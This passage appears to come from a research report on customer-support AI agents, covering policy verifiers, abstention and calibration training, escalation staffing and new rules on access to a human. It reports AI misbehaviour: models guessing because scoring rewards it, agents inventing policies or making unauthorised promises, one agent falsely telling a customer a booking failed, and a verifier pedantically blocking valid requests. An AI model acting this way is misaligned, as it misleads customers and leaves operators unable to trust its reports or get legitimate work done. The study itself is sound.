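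The researchers tested PolicyGuard on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark whose ambiguous policies Cao examined. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. PolicyGuard raised the share of tasks passed from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models passed all 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. When the verifier received the policy and the tool calls but not the conversation, it approved no changes on the tasks that required one.

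PolicyGuard also blocked 41% of GPT-5.4's attempted changes on tasks that required a change. Some of these blocks were justified, for example because the agent had skipped a step, but others were pedantic. In one Gemini run, the verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini passed that task in all four attempts without the verifier but in only one with it. In a Sonnet run, the verifier made the opposite mistake and accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held enough money. The airline's software then refused the payment.

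PolicyGuard added 13 to 45 seconds to an average conversation, depending on the model, and about a cent to its cost. A smaller verifier for GPT-5.4 removed nearly all the delay, but the agent then passed 52% of the tasks instead of 58%.

PolicyGuard runs a check only when the agent tries to change something. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a successor that intervenes earlier. A language model first turns the policy into a workflow graph of required steps and decisions. Before each reply to the customer, a verifier locates each open request in the graph, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and sends the agent a message about it. Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the agent doesn't have to remember it.

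The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four attempts.

| Domain | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The average across the three domains rose from 42% without a verifier to 62% with PolicyGuide, and most of the gain came from telecom. The retail differences could be due to chance. More than half of the telecom rules require the agent to act in a set order, compared with under 5% in the other domains. Telecom agents also have to talk customers through fixes on their own phones, such as switching off airplane mode, and then check the result. Of the tasks in these tests, this is the most similar to helping a customer repair a dryer by chat. Such a conversation may include no account changes, which explains why PolicyGuard hardly helped.

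The external verifier mattered more than the graph. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 25% on its own, 33% with the graph in its prompt and 68% with PolicyGuide. However, PolicyGuide is expensive and slow for a help chat. It cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and made conversations take about five and a half times as long. The average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to over three minutes.

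An operator can also control the order of steps without a second model judging the agent. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs on its benchmark, JourneyBench. In one, the agent receives the entire procedure in a single fixed prompt. In the other, code gives the agent one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and uses the tool's result to choose the next step. The benchmark scores each conversation from 0 to 1 on how accurately the agent filled in its tool calls, and gives a zero if any call is missing, extra or misplaced.

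GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the fixed prompt and 0.717 with step-by-step control. GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper, scored 0.649 with step-by-step control, higher than GPT-4o with the fixed prompt. When everything went smoothly, GPT-4o scored about 0.87 with either design. Step-by-step control did better when a tool failed (0.857 against 0.511) or the customer couldn't supply a detail (0.530 against 0.309). In those cases, agents with the fixed prompt often carried on regardless. These models are old, and current ones may follow a long prompt better. Step-by-step control also relies on someone having foreseen the branches. If a dryer owner mentions a burning smell and the procedure has no branch for it, the code can't give the agent an appropriate next step.

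### Advice passes through unchecked

All these systems focus on how the agent uses its tools. PolicyGuard doesn't detect a refund that the agent promises without calling the refund tool, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. JourneyBench scores tool calls but not the wording of replies. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe Skilder, a product their company sells, which blocks any tool call outside the roles that an agent has loaded. No forbidden call got through in their simulated tests, but this check doesn't cover written advice such as "bypass the thermal cut-out", which involves no tool call.

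PolicyGuide comes closest to covering what the agent says, because it gives the agent its next step before every reply. But it doesn't check the reply afterwards, so an agent told to ask about the lint filter could still add the socket tip, or worse advice. Even for account changes, PolicyGuide corrects the agent only once between customer messages, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately retries the change will succeed.

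Actions are easier to guard because each one has a name and a set of values, and nothing happens until the software executes it. An operator could guard messages the same way by holding each draft until it passes the checks on grounding and applicability. Kang and colleagues mention checking every turn as an option for operators that need wider coverage, though this takes more verifier calls. For GPT-5.4, a typical PolicyGuard check took about 8 seconds, or under 3 with the smaller verifier. If checking a message took as long, customers would wait that much longer for every reply, and the agent couldn't display its text as it wrote. To save time, the software could skip greetings and questions and check only sentences that give an instruction or make a promise, but none of these studies tested that. The language model that graded CXBench conversations read the wording only after each conversation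 had ended.

### When the document itself is wrong

A grounding check compares the reply with the documentation, so it will approve a reply that accurately repeats a wrong rule from the documentation. The definition of sufficient context has the same limitation, and Joren and colleagues state that a sufficient passage may contain an incorrect answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A support agent would probably do no better, since it has no memory of its operator's internal rules to check the page against.

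The verifier's materials can also be wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote PolicyGuard's airline checklists, and a language model reviewed them. When Kang and colleagues compared the checklists with the policy by hand, they found that 34 of the 43 rules were included exactly, 8 were included partly and 1 was missing. The checklists also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. PolicyGuard still reads the original policy alongside the checklist, which may limit the damage, but the researchers don't guarantee that it will follow the policy when the two disagree. PolicyGuide's graphs can also reproduce mistakes in the policy or add restrictions that the policy doesn't contain, so Kang and colleagues want the policy's owners to review the graphs before use.

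Software can reject a page if the operator has withdrawn it, its promotion has ended, or it belongs to another model. A misprint in the current manual would pass these checks, and a second verifier that reads the same page would probably approve it too. Finding the misprint takes evidence from outside the documentation, such as an engineer's review or a run of customers reporting that they followed page 18 exactly and the error code came back.

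## How are models trained to admit uncertainty and defer?

If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model does best by always guessing. To train a model to admit uncertainty and defer, developers can penalise wrong answers, fine-tune it on examples of "I don't know", reward it for stating its confidence accurately, or let it ask a person but deduct some reward each time. Most of these methods teach a model to judge whether an answer is true. A support agent also has to judge whether the answer is in the documentation, and few methods train it to do that.

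### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. A blank answer earns nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than a fair answer with factual errors, which could score 5 or 6.

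The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have answered incorrectly.

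Grading contributes to false answers, but they begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if every training document is accurate. They compare writing text with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, when half are valid and half are random errors. Roughly, a pretrained model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when sorting. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can only guess whether an unfamiliar one is correct. It gets half of these guesses wrong, which implies an error rate of roughly 100% when it writes such birthdays itself.

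Models make fewer mistakes about facts that are repeated often in their training data. They rarely get national capitals wrong, because many documents mention them. But if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Like many birthdays, an operator's repair terms for a particular dryer probably appear rarely in the training data, so a model is more likely to get them wrong.

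Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores hinder this by rewarding guesses. They show that this incentive exists, but not how much of models' guessing it explains. Some developers already discourage guessing. GPT-5-mini abstains often, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

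Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. An operator can create the same incentive in its own tests by scoring its agent on the share of conversations that end without a person stepping in. The operator then counts it as a failure whenever the agent honestly says the manual doesn't cover something and the customer ends up calling.

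### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Choose a threshold *t*, the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

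This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and loses otherwise.

At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 70% chance, it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

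With a penalty of 3, the SimpleQA answers in the table would score about −2.10 per question for o4-mini and −0.46 for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini, the more careful model, would have scored higher by never answering, though nobody had told either model about a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for a wrong answer written into each test question, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. They note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. The threshold worked out earlier for the wall-socket tip was about 3%, but a statement about a refund would need a far higher one. Customers won't state a threshold with their questions, so the operator has to set it.

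In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models would respond to a stated penalty. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The accuracy columns show results for questions with no stated scoring rule, and the last two columns show results for questions with a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
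|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every model's penalised score but lowered its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The lower accuracy is a real drawback, since Grok 4 lost right answers to about 13 of every 100 questions.

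The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. An operator that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its instructions will therefore probably get a more careful agent, but not one that is right 90% of the time when it answers.

### Training on examples of "I don't know"

A developer can also train a model on examples that show when to express doubt. In R-Tuning, a method from 2023, researchers tested a model on the training questions and compared its answers with the answer key. They added "I am sure" to the examples the model got right and "I am unsure" to the rest, then fine-tuned the model on them with the usual objective of making the example text as probable as possible. Models trained this way became better at expressing doubt, including on kinds of task they had not trained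 on. But the labels record which questions a particular model could answer when it was tested, so they go out of date when that model learns to answer more.

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) worked on a task closer to customer support. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to answer questions from a Samsung television manual. A language model wrote two questions with answers for each of 208 sections, which made 416 training examples. In one version, GPT-4o wrote them, so Llama 3 learned from a stronger model's output (distillation). In another, Llama 3 wrote its own (self-training).

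They then added 100 examples of "I don't know" to the self-training set. To make each one, they took an existing training question, replaced the right passage with a random one and had Llama 3 write a reply. One reply apologised for finding nothing about "selecting Dynamic mode in the provided section of the user manual". The reply names what the customer asked for, so the customer can see that the agent understood the question.

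Three linguistics students judged each system's answers to 100 questions. Half were ordinary questions about the manual, and half came from online forums, where most questions could not be answered from the manual. An "I don't know" was proper if the passage lacked the answer and improper otherwise.

| System | Hallucinations | Proper "I don't know" | Improper "I don't know" | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
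| Llama 3, no fine-tuning | 13 | 24 | 0 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 29 | 1 | 59 |
| Distillation from GPT-4o | 9 | 22 | 2 | 56 |
| Self-training | 7 | 26 | 0 | 56 |
| Self-training plus "I don't know" examples | 6 | 31 | 0 | 60 |

The remaining answers had other faults, such as leaving something out. Self-training did about as well as distillation. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text that resembles its own. In a follow-up, they made two mixtures of the training sets, and the one more familiar to Llama 3 led to more accurate answers. Self-training still needed the stronger model, because GPT-4o corrected the errors in both training sets.

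After training with the "I don't know" examples, 91 of the 100 replies were either good answers or proper abstentions, a statistically significant improvement on the original Llama 3's 75. Self-training alone produced 82, and the difference between 82 and 91 could be due to chance.

The final system never said "I don't know" when the passage contained the answer, which is encouraging because refusing answerable questions is the obvious risk of this training. But only about 60 of the questions were answerable, so the true rate of these refusals could still be as high as 5%.

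"Proper" here refers only to the passage the system received. The full manual presumably explains Dynamic mode, since the question came from a set written about the manual. The fine-tuned reply is accurate about "the provided section", but a customer may conclude that the manual has no answer.

Random passages are also easy to recognise as irrelevant. A page about picture compression, for example, looks nothing like the answer to most questions. In DiagFlowBench, most models recognised unrelated questions but struggled with symptoms that resembled the procedure. The forum questions were a harder test because GPT-4o had picked the most relevant passage for each, but hallucinations still fell from 9 in 50 to 4 in 50. An operator could probably reduce them further by training on near misses, such as the TD30 page for a question about the TD40.

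Wording matters in these examples too. One forum user asked whether the television supported HDR10, a picture format, and a system replied, "No, this document does not mention HDR 10". Lewis and colleagues counted this as an error, because the "No" seems to answer the question about the television.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The next method has the model state a number with every answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state its confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

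reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims certainty, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 0.6, its reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. In general, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance *p*, and that average is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that it can be surer about.

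Some measures of confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, but it could score 0 by giving a clearly wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs to answer from. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

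| Training | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, which was much lower than with the ordinary reward but still too high for an operator to rely on the stated confidence. For example, suppose the agent states 80% confidence in its answers about a newly launched dryer but is right 59% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, it loses 0.64 points on average by answering, even though its stated confidence is above the threshold.

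The model's ability to rank its answers by confidence carried over better to the new tasks. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the new ones. An operator could therefore check a few hundred answers about the new dryer by hand and adjust the threshold based on the results. The ranking is still weak, since random ranking would score 0.5.

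A model that states its confidence still gives an answer every time, so the operator has to decide the confidence level below which to withhold it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

*RL-ARC* (October 2026) starts from the same reward combination of correctness and squared error and adds an auxiliary measure of the model's confidence in its reasoning. It aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

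### Learning when to ask a person

A threshold for abstaining doesn't account for what happens after the model abstains. "I don't know" means paying for a call if a technician can take the question, but it leaves the customer with a broken dryer if nobody can. Learning to defer, a line of research that predates today's chatbots, includes the cost and skill of the person who would take over in the training objective.

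Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of asking a person. The agent is right with probability *p*, and the person with probability *h*. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*. The agent should therefore answer when

*p* > *h* − *c*/*L*.

In the dryer example, the call costs £12. If the technician is right 95% of the time and a wrong answer costs £60, the agent should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.95 − 12/60 = 0.75. If a wrong answer costs £600, the threshold rises to 0.93. At night, when the call costs £30, the threshold for the £60 mistake falls to 0.45. If technicians are also poor at diagnosing a particular fault, *h* is low and the agent gains less by asking.

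In training, the system tries to minimise the average of these costs over past cases. This average jumps whenever the system switches from answering to asking, so neural networks, which learn by small adjustments, can't minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) devised a smooth substitute and proved that minimising it leads to the best rule, given enough data. Their systems chose from a fixed list of labels, such as the categories of an image, whereas a support agent writes free text. The method also needs a record of what a person would have answered in each case, which few companies are likely to have for questions their agent handled alone.

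### Training on real customer-service conversations

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, worked with conversations from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their benchmark, OlaBench, includes 1,000 conversations that test for four kinds of hallucination:

- **Factual** (481 conversations): the agent states something false or invented about the business.
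- **Misuse of retrieved results** (321): the agent finds relevant text but misapplies it or adds details to it. Forced mapping would mostly belong here.
- **Relevance** (144): the reply sounds plausible but misses what the customer needs.
- **Logical inconsistency** (54): the reasoning hangs together but conflicts with how the business actually works.

A language model trained to judge replies rates each one. It agreed with human experts 82.6% of the time, so small differences between the rates below mean little. The rates are higher than ordinary customers would see because human annotators chose these conversations from past sessions with potential safety problems.

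In the OlaMind training, the researchers first used one model to extract the reasoning and strategies behind replies by ByteDance's best human staff, then fine-tuned a separate commercial model on new replies written in the same way. They then used reinforcement learning, at first rewarding only service quality and later also penalising hallucinations and risky statements such as unauthorised promises. In the last stage, a hallucinated reply lost 3 points, while a perfect mark for dialogue quality earned 1.

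| Stage | Hallucination rate | Risky statements | Dialogue quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.7% | 31.1% | 3.28 |
| After imitating expert reasoning | 43.9% | 11.1% | 3.81 |
| After rewards for service | 38.1% | 13.6% | 4.25 |
| After adding the penalties | 19.7% | 8.7% | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 16.5% | 40.6% | 3.61 |

Training the model to reason and write like the best staff nearly doubled its hallucination rate. Gao and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but they had selected and rewritten the training examples for dialogue quality, and a confident, specific reply probably scores well on that whether or not it is true. Most of the final stage's improvement only reversed that increase. The finished system hallucinated only 4 points less often than the original model and slightly more often than GPT-5.2, which had no such training.

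The hallucination penalty clearly helped. When the researchers left it out of the last stage, the rate was 32.7% according to the paper's results table, or 27.7% according to its text. An operator that fine-tunes an agent on its best staff's conversations should measure how often the agent makes false statements before and after, because a friendlier agent may also be less accurate.

In one example, a customer couldn't find the "Gold Coins section" of an app. The model trained only for service invented a "system policy" to explain this and promised that its workarounds "will work". After training with the penalties, the model attributed the missing section to "optimization tests" and made no promises.

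Some of the rewards resemble learning to defer. For each training conversation, a language model wrote a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. In one published list, the agent handles account recovery and a customer asks whether closing an account will affect a linked shop. The agent earns 5 points for transferring the question and loses 2 for answering it directly. But the list deducts nothing for the time of the person who takes over, so the agent learns which topics to transfer but not when a transfer is worth that person's time.

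Another list deducts points for uncertain words such as "maybe". The agent in that conversation only had to ask the customer to pick a record from a menu, so it had nothing to be uncertain about. An operator who applied the same criterion to troubleshooting would train the agent to stop saying when it is unsure.

ByteDance also tested the finished system on live customers. The share of sessions that users marked as resolved rose by 23.67% on average, and the share that went to a person fell by 6.6%. Neither figure shows whether the agent deferred at the right moments. A customer who has just received a false assurance may well mark the session as resolved. Human annotators who checked live conversations daily found hallucinations in under 10% of them, which is still a lot for a customer-facing system.

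### Do reasoning models abstain less?

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, did badly at abstaining, or declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

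*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable questions from unsolvable ones but failed to explicitly refuse the unsolvable ones. This fits the argument about incentives, since a reward for right answers doesn't encourage a model to report that a question has none.

Later results suggest that the problem comes more from the rewards than from the reasoning. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models, but o4-mini declined 2.6% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%. Damani's model also reasons before it answers, and its calibration improved. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular model in late 2026. But overconfidence persists. The four models that scored below zero at the higher penalties were all reasoning models, and the agents that sent requests to Eng Platform without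 a rule to support it ran on an even newer model.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. That is true in principle, but a model that always abstained would be useless.

### True is not the same as documented

Confidence that a statement is true doesn't show that it is documented. For example, a manual may leave out a true fact about a clogged filter. It may also contain a false statement because of a misprint.

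Theories of hallucination differ on whether a hallucination is a false statement or one missing from the source documents. In an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement in the documents the training text comes from. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, this framework has no notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A support agent needs to track something close to this, with the operator's documentation in place of Wikipedia, whereas the benchmarks with answer keys measure whether statements are true.

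What a model learns depends on what its training counts as right:

| Method | What counts as right in training | What the model learns to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | The answer matches a key | Truth |
| R-Tuning | The model's own answer matched the key | Truth |
| Squared-error confidence | The answer matches the key | Truth |
| Learning to defer | The answer matches the key, set against a person's record | Truth, compared with a person |
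| Samsung "I don't know" examples | The passage contains the answer | Whether this passage documents it |
| ByteDance hallucination penalty | A judge finds no false claim and no misused source | A mixture of both |

In Damani's experiment, the researchers removed necessary paragraphs from most questions, but a model that remembered the answer still earned the full reward for high confidence. That is reasonable in a trivia test, but a support agent trained the same way could confidently state a refund period from memory, without any documentation to support it.

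The same reward formula would train the model to report the chance that its answer is documented if the label *a* were 1 when a passage supports the answer and 0 when none does. The labels would have to come from people or from a grounding check, which makes errors. None of these studies tried this.

An agent needs only this second kind of confidence to make a commitment, because the company's rules determine what the company owes. It needs both kinds to make a suggestion like the wall socket. Confidence that the tip will work helps it decide whether to offer the tip, and confidence that the manual contains the tip helps it decide whether to flag the tip as undocumented.

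## What makes escalation to a person work?

Escalation works when the agent stops in time and the case reaches someone who is available, knows what has already happened and can settle it. That person's answer was also missing from the documentation. If the operator tests the answer and adds it there, the agent can handle the next customer with the same problem alone.

### When the agent should stop trying

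Five events should end the agent's own attempt:

- **A safety hazard.** If a dryer smells of burning, the agent gives the safety instruction and passes the case on without further troubleshooting.
- **A commitment that the documentation doesn't support.** The case should go to someone who can approve the refund or repair, which a technician often can't.
- **A documented procedure that has failed.** The owner has cleaned the filter and the E4 code is still there. The agent may first offer a harmless tip such as the wall socket, but it shouldn't work through a list of guesses.
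- **Conflicting documents.** If one page sets compensation at $200 and another at $175, and no date or status shows which applies, the agent shouldn't choose.
- **A request for a person.** The agent can ask one question to find the right team, but the customer shouldn't have to argue.

An agent won't reliably notice all of these. At Redwood Inference, the agents sent requests to a team without any sign of recognising that the rule was missing. Ordinary code can help by counting failed steps and checking for words such as "smoke" or "speak to a person", but it will also raise false alarms, such as when someone asks about a dryer in smoke grey.

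### What should travel with the case

The person who takes over needs to know what the customer has tried, which of those steps were undocumented and what the agent told them. For the dryer, the note could read:

> The customer's TD40 shows code E4. The customer did the reset and cleaned the filter (manual, page 18), but the code is still there. The agent also suggested another wall socket, which isn't in the manual. The customer moved the plug, without using an extension lead, and nothing changed. On cost, the agent said, "I can't confirm whether a repair would be free, but the service team can check your warranty." The open questions are what to do next about E4 and whether the warranty covers a repair.

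A technician who doesn't know about the socket may suggest it again. If the agent had suggested something worse, such as taking off the back panel, the technician would need to check for damage first. The agent's exact words matter most when money is involved. The service team can't tell from a note like "discussed warranty" whether the customer expects a free repair.

The note should also record what the agent's tools did, separately from what the agent said they did. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania et al., 2026) tested AI systems on building support agents for simulated companies. One of the resulting agents told a customer that "the booking did not go through" when it had. A person who took over the case and read only the conversation might have booked the trip again. Software can copy tool results and the agent's promises from the logs, which is safer than asking the agent to summarise its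 own mistakes.

### How many people does it take?

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations over a ten-hour day, 6% of them involve a documentation gap, and an escalated case takes a person 12 minutes on average. Escalating every gap means 600 cases, or 120 hours of work, which is a full day for twelve people. Escalating only the riskier third means 200 cases, or 40 hours, which is a full day for four. Those numbers of people would be just enough if cases arrived at even intervals, but cases arrive in clumps, so the team needs some spare capacity.

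Call centres estimate how much with a standard queueing result:

average wait = *P* / (*sμ* − *λ*),

where *s* is the number of staff, *μ* is the number of cases each can finish in an hour, *λ* is the number that arrive in an hour, and *P* is the chance that a new case finds everyone busy. *P* comes from the Erlang C formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random, handling times vary and nobody hangs up. With six people and 20 cases an hour, *P* is 0.28, so the average wait is 0.28/(30 − 20) = 0.028 hours, or 1.7 minutes. Keeping the average under two minutes takes 6 people for the riskier third and 15 for every gap.

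Suppose the operator hires the six, and the agent then starts to escalate cases it should have handled itself. Each of these cases also takes 12 minutes.

| False alarms a day | Staff time in use | Average wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1.7 minutes | 2% |
| 40 | 80% | 5 minutes | 12% |
| 80 | 93% | 25 minutes | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

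Adding forty cases triples the wait, and adding another forty multiplies it again by almost five. The third row is a long-run average. A queue that starts empty each morning wouldn't reach it in ten hours, though a lunchtime rush could still cause waits that long. An escalation trigger can overwhelm the team with a hundred false alarms, even though that is only about 1% of the 9,800 conversations that didn't need a person.

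An operator in this position could put hazards at the front of the queue and offer everyone else a call at a fixed time. A customer asking about a refund, for example, can usually wait until the afternoon. If the operator instead made the agent escalate less often, some real hazards would not reach a person.

### Measures that reward improvising

Many operators judge a support agent by containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who gets a reply and closes the chat without asking for a person counts as a success. The containment rate is the same whether the reply solved the problem or the customer gave up.

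In the staffing example, an agent that escalates the riskier 200 cases has a containment rate of 98%, while one that improvises answers to all of them has a rate of 100%. If a quarter of those improvised answers are wrong, the second agent misleads 50 customers a day in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. Some of those customers will come back, and each return visit that ends without escalation counts as another success.

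Vendors' pricing can add to the pressure. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. An operator that escalates a conversation therefore no longer pays for both the software and the employee. But the vendor earns nothing from that conversation, so it has a reason to design an agent that avoids handing customers to a person.

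An operator can count an escalation as a success when the person who took the case agrees that it was needed. It can also count repeat contacts about the same problem within a week as failures. Staff can read some of the conversations that the agent closed alone, but random sampling finds improvised answers slowly. In the example, 400 of the 9,800 conversations that stayed with the agent had a gap, so a reviewer who read 100 at random would find about four. Sampling from conversations where the search found no good passage would find many more.

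### Rules on access to a person

Lawmakers have begun to require businesses to give customers access to a person. California's Assembly Bill 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. During business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a person through a simple command or menu choice. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep later holds under 15 minutes each and an hour in total, and they may not present their chatbots as human.

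The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. A business meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply. With 80 false alarms a day, the six-person team above would miss the 15-minute limit for half its customers, but it could still comply by booking appointments.

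An earlier draft set a tighter deadline, requiring businesses to connect every customer within five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected in March that this was too rigid. In June, the business group CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether the live representative had to be able to resolve the issue. The final text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or technical help. It doesn't require that person to be able to resolve the issue, so a business could apparently comply by connecting a dryer owner to someone who only repeats what the manual says.

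New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rules on 20 October 2026. By Brinsa's account, a business with an automated system and no route to a person would be presumed to be breaking them unless it proved otherwise. The route should be a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may offer one of seven alternatives, including a callback with a stated timeframe. The rules cover old phone menus as well as AI.

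The New York proposal would also require companies to avoid giving customers irrelevant or incorrect information, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The California law has no such provision, and it requires companies to connect a customer to a person only when the customer asks. That helps customers who know they are stuck, but improvised advice mostly harms customers who don't know, because a confident, invented answer gives them no reason to ask for a person.

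### From a gap to a tested procedure

Once a person has settled a case, the operator can add the answer to the documentation so that the same question doesn't have to be escalated again. Suppose ten recurring questions account for 150 of the 600 daily gaps. Documenting their answers would cut the team needed to handle every gap from 15 people to 12.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, tested whether an agent can do part of this work itself. They treat a policy as a function that permits or denies each action *a* in each situation *s*. The gap is the set of pairs on which the written policy and the one the company actually wants disagree:

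{(*s*, *a*) : written(*s*, *a*) ≠ wanted(*s*, *a*)}.

An agent that follows the written policy perfectly still gets these pairs wrong. In one example, a shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the same product. The shop would also replace a broken chair with an identical one, but nobody wrote that down.

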